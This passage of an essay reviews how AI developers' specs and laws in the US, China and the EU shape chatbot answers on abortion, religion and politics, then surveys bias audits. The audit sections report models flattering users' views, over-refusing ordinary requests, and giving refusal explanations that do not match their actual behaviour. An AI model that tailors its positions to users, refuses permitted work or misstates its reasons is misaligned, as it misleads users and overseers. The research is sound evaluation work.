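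The October 2026 version gives a better reason for restraint. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants, or what future society should choose. The model should instead bring up relevant information and overlooked consequences, and help the user reflect. This reason would apply however much people disagree, and even when the model was probably right, because the people affected should make the decision themselves.

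The Verge Today's *Chatgpt ethics specs humanism* criticizes an earlier version of OpenAI's spec for focusing too much on single answers. It objects that even where OpenAI admits no answer is correct, the company expects ChatGPT to give an "objective" evaluation of whether one exists. The column adds that asking questions is an important part of ethics, and Hills would probably agree. The criticism applies most strongly to verdicts, which OpenAI mostly tells its model to avoid, but a tidy survey of views can also make users feel that the thinking has been done for them.

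Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious weakness in rules about contested questions. Slavery is an easy case, and an example about conversion therapy or polygamy would have been far more informative.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgment. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues concede in *Claude's Constitution* that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify, but they worry about what rigidly following a rule teaches a model. If they trained Claude always to recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, even when this didn't help, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule against ever expressing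 a moral view could presumably have the same effect.

The constitution sets some defaults for contested subjects. Claude should err on the side of giving balanced information about politics, and generally avoid unsolicited political opinions "in the same way that most professionals interacting with the public do". It should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Operators, the companies that build products on Claude, can change these defaults within limits, for example to provide one-sided arguments on a website for practising debates.

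The comparison with professionals is helpful up to a point. A pharmacist who told her customers what to think about abortion would be overstepping, partly because they came for medicine. But someone who asks Claude whether abortion is wrong wants help with that question. The word "unsolicited" also leaves open what Claude should do when a user asks for its opinion. A pharmacist might politely change the subject, but a priest or a philosophy tutor might well answer, and it is not obvious which of these Claude most resembles.

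Askell and colleagues want Claude to care genuinely about people, to have the practical wisdom to act on that care, and to approach moral questions with the rigour and humility appropriate to open empirical ones. They don't give it a fixed set of correct values. They admit that this stance is not fully neutral. Someone who believes that God has revealed the moral law could object to treating ethics as an open inquiry. Anthropic is right to admit this, because a company that claimed to have no moral starting point would be misleading its users.

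Two parts of the constitution are in tension on contested questions. Askell and colleagues treat answers that are deliberately vague to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty. They also accept a version of the argument from influence and want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, which favours reticence. Claude can in principle satisfy both by openly declining to give an opinion, but a reader can't predict from the document when it will.

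That unpredictability is the main drawback of the approach. If Claude gave its opinion about eating meat but not about euthanasia, nobody could tell from the constitution whether it had made a mistake. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should survey the views on both questions, so anyone could identify the opinion about meat as an error. Mowshowitz still prefers an emphasis on character. He regrets that OpenAI removed "love humanity" and "be curious" in October 2026 under the heading of style, because he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style.

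### Two questions under both documents

The next table shows how the two companies seem to want their models to respond when users ask about euthanasia and the afterlife. The OpenAI column combines the 2025 wording on moral questions with the October 2026 rule about perspectives.

| Query | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Is euthanasia wrong? | A survey answer with the law, social norms and the strongest arguments, and no recommendation | Balanced information from several perspectives, because there is no moral consensus |
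| What do you think about euthanasia? | Probably still a survey | A matter of judgment, since the user has solicited an opinion |
| Give me the case against euthanasia. | A one-sided case, because the user explicitly asked for it | The same |
| Was the Nazis' "euthanasia" of disabled people wrong? | Yes, because it was a clear wrong | Yes, because there is a moral consensus |
| Is there life after death? | The significant views, in proportion to their acceptance and evidence | Probably several perspectives, with honesty about the uncertainty |

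The documents differ less on euthanasia than their philosophies suggest. Both would have the engine explain that some people see helping a dying patient to end her life as an act of mercy, while others think doctors must never kill or fear that disabled patients would be pressured to die. Neither document requires the engine to state how many people hold each view. The answer under OpenAI's document would depend more on the country, because the document mentions law and social norms, and euthanasia is legal in the Netherlands but a crime in Poland.

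Neither document handles the question about the afterlife well. OpenAI's guidance on moral questions doesn't apply, because the question isn't about what is right. The general instruction to weigh views by acceptance and evidence does apply, but the two measures conflict here. Belief in an afterlife is very common worldwide. A neuroscientist might reply that all the evidence ties the mind to a working brain, and a Christian might answer that the resurrection of Jesus is evidence too. The engine would have to decide what counts as evidence, which is much of what the neuroscientist and the Christian disagree about.

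The same problem arises when a question takes an afterlife for granted. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 the company clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This would help with the search for India's ugliest language. But a widow might ask what her husband can see from heaven. If the engine treats her premise as unsupported, it sides with the sceptics. If it answers within her beliefs, it doesn't necessarily endorse them, any more than explaining Hindu beliefs about rebirth endorses Hinduism.

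Anthropic's constitution sets a default against volunteering political opinions, which wouldn't stop Claude from telling the widow that death is probably the end. Other parts of the constitution make such a reply unlikely, because Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about the people it talks to and to offer several perspectives where consensus is lacking. But these are general considerations, and neither company seems to have written rules for God, free will or the soul that are as specific as its rules for politics. This may be because politicians are more likely to complain about political bias.

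AI consciousness is the exception, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for something close to the answer that the evidence supports. At Anthropic, Askell and colleagues express uncertainty about whether Claude might be conscious. They don't treat Claude's reports as evidence either way, for much the same reason that a denial it was trained to give wouldn't change the odds that it is conscious. In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI told its model not to claim confidently that it is or isn't conscious, and to acknowledge the debate if a user pressed it.

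### Google, xAI and Meta

Google has published less. In its overview of the Gemini app, it says Gemini should offer multiple perspectives on subjective topics unless the user requests a particular one. Google applies this to anything that primary or authoritative sources can't verify. Its example is a question about what is best or worst, but the test would cover the existence of God more naturally than any of the other companies' rules would. Applied strictly, it would also cover whether slavery was wrong, because no primary source can verify a moral judgment.

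Google has also used refusal, restricting Gemini's answers about elections in 2024. In March 2025, TechCrunch found that Gemini still sometimes failed to name the sitting American president. A filter that blocks questions by subject will block plain factual questions along with contested ones.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts of its model Grok in May 2025, after Grok had brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about abortion or the war in Gaza. The company then added an instruction that Grok's answers should not stem from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and that if someone asked about its preferences, it should give its own reasoned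 perspective. This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's default, since it asks for a verdict with reasons. The episode is also a good argument for publishing system prompts, because outsiders could see what xAI had changed.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that leading language models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to articulate both sides of contentious issues. It reported that the new models declined to discuss debated political and social topics less than 2 percent of the time, down from 7 percent. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, objected that presenting both sides can put junk science on the same level as established research. Whether that happens depends on which questions Meta treats as having two sides, and the company didn't publish a test for deciding this.

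### The American order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which means a model should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality, which means a model should be a nonpartisan tool. Its developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

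Because of the word "intentionally", this rule mostly requires neutrality of aim. A developer hasn't broken it if a model favours legal euthanasia only because of its training text. The last clause also lets a company disclose an ideological judgment instead of removing it. The order mentions system prompts, specifications and evaluations as suitable disclosures, so documents like the Model Spec may help a company qualify for federal contracts.

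In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and obtain basic documents from vendors, including an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's development and limitations, and instructions for users. Vendors must also give users a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that needs more can ask about training, system prompts and tests for bias, but it should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's internal parameters. Vendors owe this information to the government as a customer, so the guidance gives a member of the public who asks ChatGPT about abortion no right to it.

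Critics object that a neutrality mandate lets the state define neutrality. The order supports their case, because its main example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, under which it lists "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism. A company whose engine treats the status of trans women as an open question, or systemic racism as a subject for research, can't easily tell whether the engine would satisfy an official who regards both ideas as dogma. A later administration could keep the wording and replace the examples with conservative ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the campaign against "woke AI" a civil liberties nightmare and warned that it would pressure companies to abandon efforts to reduce bias.

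Supporters can reply that a government may choose what it buys, and that taxpayers shouldn't have to fund a tool that campaigns against half of them. This is a fair point about a model that drafts letters for a federal agency, but it is weaker if companies sell the government the same model they offer everyone else, because changes made for the government then reach the whole public. Officials can also use the standard as leverage. In October 2025, David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "woke AI" through state regulation.

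The order has little to do with metaphysics. None of its examples concerns religion, though an answer from a federal model that there is no God would presumably be an ideological judgment. The American constitution might be a better guide, since it forbids the government to establish a religion.

### China's content rules

China's rules apply to engines that serve the public, whoever owns them. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The measures also forbid discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and sex.

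A technical standard from 2024 turned these principles into tests. Each provider needed a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the first bank and at most 5 percent of the second. The second bank had to cover China's political system, beliefs, culture and history, among other subjects. A model could therefore fail by avoiding everything sensitive. It had to discuss the political system in an acceptable way rather than leave users to decide. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

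China's rules also affect answers to metaphysical questions. General rules for online content prohibit promoting cults and "feudal superstition" or undermining the state's religious policy, and organisations need a licence to provide religious information online. An engine could probably report what Buddhists believe about rebirth. Recommending the belief would be riskier for its provider, though recommending atheism would be much safer because the Communist Party is officially atheist. The listed prohibitions don't include the ethics of euthanasia, so companies have more freedom on that subject as long as their answers don't criticise the government.

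Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties, describes rules like these as a way of building censorship into AI systems. The Chinese government defends them as necessary for security and social stability. An engine that gives one permitted answer to hundreds of millions of people might reduce open conflict. But a shared error is hardest to correct in this case, because the people who notice it may not be allowed to point it out.

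### The European Union's duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that secretly manipulated a patient into refusing treatment, but almost certainly not one that gently moved its users towards a different view of free will, since it would be hard to show any harm. The EU has not defined what counts as a neutral answer.

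Companies that make the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 names harmful manipulation as one of them. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large search engines to assess each year how they affect fundamental rights and public debate, and to undergo independent audits. Google Search is one of these search engines, so the assessment covers its AI Overviews.

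These duties address the argument from influence more directly than the American order does, because they require companies to examine an engine's effects as well as its makers' intentions. They may also be easier to satisfy in form only, because a company chooses many of its own measurements and regulators have not agreed how much an engine may shift opinion on abortion before the shift counts as a risk. In a 2025 report, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued that the Digital Services Act's vague duties to reduce risk push companies to remove lawful speech.

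The AI Act requires people to be told that they are talking to a machine, but this disclosure doesn't show which views the machine's answers favor. Requiring companies to publish an engine's instructions on moral and religious questions would be more useful, but European law doesn't explicitly give users a right to see them.

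## How do current systems answer?

Under OpenAI's rules, a model should set out the arguments about abortion without taking a stance, and Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed. In July 2026, neither company's model fully met these standards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position on whether abortion should be legal in more than 90% of its replies. Claude Opus 4.8 seldom took one, but did so far more often when replying to strong opponents of abortion than to anyone else.

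For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most of them, the user first revealed a political outlook over seven messages. The abortion conversations used five outlooks, ranging from a strong conservative who called abortion murder to a strong liberal who wanted it legal without qualification. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, whatever the reply. In other conversations, the user opened with the question, without first revealing an outlook. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user.

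Two of the tested models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also judged whether each reply took a position and, if it did, scored the position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They agreed on whether a reply took a position 94 percent of the time, and the main results hold with either judge alone. Replies that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as refusals. Many of the refusals in the table are of this kind, and some are long. The last two columns show the lowest and highest average scores for replies to the five groups of users.

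| System | Refusals | Lowest group average | Highest group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers | Too few answers |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | No answers | No answers |

GPT-5.5 told liberals that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strong conservatives something like a compromise. When it had no information about the user, its answers averaged 6.79, on the permissive side. Grok's answers were restrictive or in the middle for everyone. Gemma refused every time, but it is a model that Google releases for others to build on, so we can't infer from its refusals how the Gemini app would reply.

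Claude took a position in 35 percent of its replies to strong conservatives and in about 3 percent of its replies to everyone else. Some of those positions favoured legal abortion and others favoured restrictions, so Claude wasn't simply agreeing with the user. But it still treated users unequally, and they can't detect this because each sees only one conversation.

### What users reveal, and what happens when they press

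A system that declines to answer may also have already leaned towards the user's view. In an exploratory analysis, Timoneda had the judges score the replies that users got while they were still explaining their views. The last of these replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals with DeepSeek, and 3.65 and 8.26 with Mistral. Both systems then mostly declined to say whether abortion should be legal.

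Systems reacted differently when users pressed for a direct answer. Gemma began with long surveys and, when pressed, replied that the question has no objective answer. By the second press, Grok 4.3 had taken a position when talking with 62 percent of moderate conservatives. The pressure was mild, since users asked for a straight answer but didn't argue for a particular one. Timoneda cites research by Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

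All six systems moved a long way towards the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on abortion is a policy and not an inability to adapt. This seems right, though training could have produced some of the differences in their answers to different users by accident.

On settled questions, most systems' answers changed little with the user's views. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. Replies on climate change were scored, with 10 representing the scientific consensus. For GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, average scores with the strongest sceptics and the firmest believers differed by less than 0.2 points. Gemma took a position in only about half of its replies to sceptics. Grok averaged 9.64 when it had no information about the user but 6.78 with strong sceptics, and roughly a quarter of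 its replies to sceptics fully agreed with them. Pressing Grok for a direct answer moved its score back towards the consensus by 0.85 points each time.

A system's behaviour on one contested topic does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Claude refused 96 percent of the time when asked whether Catalonia should be independent, and it refused unionist and separatist users at the same rate. DeepSeek mostly refused to answer on abortion, but it answered most users on Catalonia and shifted its answers towards their views.

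Behaviour also changes between versions. Timoneda ran the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026. That version seldom took a position before the second press, and then mostly with liberals. Its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives but no longer towards liberals, who received answers averaging between 3.9 and 4.7. The change fits Elon Musk's stated wish for a less progressive model, but outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended it. Nobody can repeat the earlier test, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

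### Writing about Swedish politics

People also ask engines to write things for them. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and opinion pieces, for each of 107 policy proposals. The researchers worded every request in neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions, which made 148,302 requests in all. Another model sorted the texts by how far they supported the proposal, but the researchers had not yet finished checking its work against human coders.

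The models refused only 0.9 percent of the time. The table covers neutral requests. For each model, it shows the number of proposals, out of 107, for which at least half of the model's texts were wholly supportive, and the number for which at least half were balanced.

| Model | Mostly wholly supportive | Mostly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 |
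| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 |

No model mostly opposed any proposal. The proposals pointed in different political directions, so this isn't a lean to the left or right. The wording of the requests probably contributed. Bruinsma and colleagues give "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as an example of a neutral request, but many people would take it as a request for the case in favour.

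The researchers also compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, on a scale from −2 (complete disagreement with a proposal) to +2 (complete agreement). All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party and the country's largest, at an average distance of about 1.5 points. But the differences between the parties' distances from the models were not statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign that most models are centrist.

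That result is partly an artifact of the measure. The parties' positions could be −2, −1, 1 or 2, but not 0. A model that wrote only balanced text would always score 0, so its distance from a party would be the average strength of that party's opinions, a number between 1 and 2. The party with the mildest opinions would come out closest, whether left or right.

Results on single issues are more informative. Grok's texts scored +1.92 on repealing Sweden's gender recognition law, while the other models averaged +0.79. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok's texts scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83. Grok's texts were also more favourable than the others' to deporting immigrants for minor offences and to banning the burqa in public.

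### Tests of American politics

The Washington Post asked six models political questions in June 2026 and found that most leaned left. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5's answers were the most slanted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time. Even Grok and Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, leaned left more often than not. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) also reports that ChatGPT gave left-leaning arguments most often and that Gemini offered both perspectives.

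A month earlier, the company Forum AI had reached a different conclusion about Grok after asking four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favored the left, while Grok's mostly favored the right. Nearly 36 percent of the four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also found that 90 percent of election answers failed, but this figure is less useful as a measure of bias because answers could also fail for their accuracy or choice of sources.

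### Criticising governments

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, found a bias that has little to do with left and right (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). In March 2026 it asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where none of the laws restricting such criticism apply.

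On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests about the permissive places and 34 percent of requests about the restrictive ones. The gap varied widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
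| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Donald Trump all five times the Board asked, but never wrote one against Xi Jinping. It sometimes explained its refusals by citing a rule against such flyers about any political leader, but the Trump flyers would have broken that rule. Users would therefore be unwise to rely on a model's explanation for refusing. The Board couldn't determine the real cause, which might be the training text, deliberate restrictions or caution about users' safety.

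The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether the user should support a government. The models refused 41 percent of these requests for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. But they were less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, often because protesting there is dangerous. That is sensible advice for someone in Riyadh, but it doesn't help someone in Brisbane who asks whether a protest is justified.

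The content and tone of an answer can also vary with the language of the question. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes research published in Nature in which ChatGPT replied in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a study of 309,815 conversations on subjective matters, found that Claude emphasised warmth most in Hindi and Arabic and rigour most in English and Russian, after controlling for the topic and the values users expressed. Someone who asks in Hindi whether she was right to leave her husband may therefore get a gentler reply than someone who asks in Russian, though Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of this variation users would want.

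### The companies' own tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) presents a test built on pairs of requests from opposite sides, for example to defend the Democrats' health policy and then the Republicans'. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests got equally thorough and helpful replies. Three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
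- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a reply acknowledged the other side.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declined to help.

Even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok to 9 percent for Llama.

Claude graded the replies in Anthropic's test, but it didn't get the top score itself, and when GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92 percent of the time. A bigger concern is that Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its own app, which asks for balance on political questions, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The test also covers only single requests, mostly about American politics. And a model that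 argues well for whichever side the user names would get a high score, regardless of what it said when asked for its own view.

OpenAI's October 2025 test used about 500 prompts, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI graded the replies for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual replies showed any political bias. That estimate covers all replies, including those about recipes, homework and computer code. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, almost a tenth of the political replies could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

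Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models follow the whole Model Spec. They wrote 596 prompts to test 225 of its provisions, and GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply from 1 to 7, with 6 or 7 counting as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. These totals are weak evidence of how the models answer questions about abortion or God, because there were fewer than three prompts per provision on average and most of the provisions concern other matters, such as following instructions or writing well.

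### Why the results disagree

GPT took sides more than any other system in Timoneda's audit and had the strongest slant in the Post's test, yet it wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish study. The studies used different versions of GPT and different requests. A model can write a balanced essay on a tax proposal and still take a side when someone demands a straight answer about abortion.

Refusal rates vary even more, because researchers define refusal differently. The table compares four tests of different Claude models.

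| Test | Request | Treatment of a reply that covers both sides | Claude's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timoneda | Say whether abortion should be legal | Refusal, unless the model endorses the balance | 92% |
| Oversight Board | Write a flyer or limerick against a government | Usually irrelevant, since the task is one-sided | 16% or 59% |
| Anthropic | Help one political side, then the other | Credit for acknowledging the other side | 3% to 5% |
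| Bruinsma and colleagues | Write a text about a proposal | Balanced text | 0.9% |

Many researchers score refusals as moderate answers, which would be 5 on Timoneda's scale. If a system takes a position equally often with every group of users, this multiplies the gap between groups by the share of replies that take a position. DeepSeek's group averages on abortion were up to 8.12 points apart. It took a position in 24 percent of its replies, so counting the rest as 5 reduces the gap to 0.24 × 8.12, or 1.95 points. The next table gives the same calculation for the other systems. These estimates are rough because the systems refused some groups more often than others.

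| System | Largest gap between groups, refusals left out | Largest gap, refusals counted as 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.12 | 1.95 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3.98 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.58 | 3.33 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.70 | 0.37 |

DeepSeek adapts to its users more than twice as much as GPT does when refusals are left out, but GPT adapts the most by a wide margin when refusals are counted as moderate. Leaving refusals out shows what happens to users who get a position from the system, while counting them gives a better idea of its effect on everyone who asks. But counting them can also hide a change of direction. Timoneda reports similar averages on this method for Grok 3 (5.10) and Grok 4.3 (4.72), although the newer version had stopped accommodating liberals. Excluding refusals, however, leaves few replies to analyse, only 122 in Grok's case. Under the most unfavourable assumptions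 about what the refused answers would have been, only GPT's tendency to side with its users on abortion is certain to remain. Researchers would do best to publish both the share of replies that take a position and the positions themselves.

Forced-choice tests also make it harder to tell how chatbots answer users. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots with political quizzes, in which Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. The quizzes placed the others on the political spectrum, but based on answers they might never have given unprompted. Free text is better evidence of what users will read, though a quiz can show which way a model leans when it has to choose.

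Tests that ask only one question per conversation miss whatever happens later in it. Grok 3, the first version of Grok that Timoneda tested, would have looked almost silent on abortion in such a test. Most tests also leave out what an engine remembers about its user from earlier conversations. Bruinsma has said his group wants to study this next.

The same answers can seem left-wing in one country and moderate in another. In an earlier American study with a similar design, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that their own result differed partly because Swedish politics are generally further to the left. Recommending generous public healthcare, for example, is partisan in the United States but mostly uncontroversial in Sweden. A finding that a model "leans left" is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers specify the country.

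### God, free will and the afterlife

The evidence on metaphysical and religious questions is much more limited. Wingate, Israelsen and their colleagues studied everyday advice and religious conversion, not what models say when asked whether God exists. Lopez-Sola and colleagues asked models about the nature of reality and free will, but collected only 3,360 answers, compared with almost 150,000 texts in the Swedish study alone. Their questions also had fixed options, the same weakness as political quizzes.

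Claude and DeepSeek treated abortion and Catalonia differently, so we can't assume that a model treats God as it treats abortion. Researchers could adapt Timoneda's method fairly easily to test this. A scripted user would reveal that she is a devout Catholic, a Muslim, an atheist or undecided, ask whether God exists, and press twice for a direct answer. The results would show whether believers and atheists get the same reply, and whether a system that first surveys the arguments ends up agreeing with both. Scoring would be harder than for abortion, because a scale from atheism to theism has no obvious place for a Buddhist answer.
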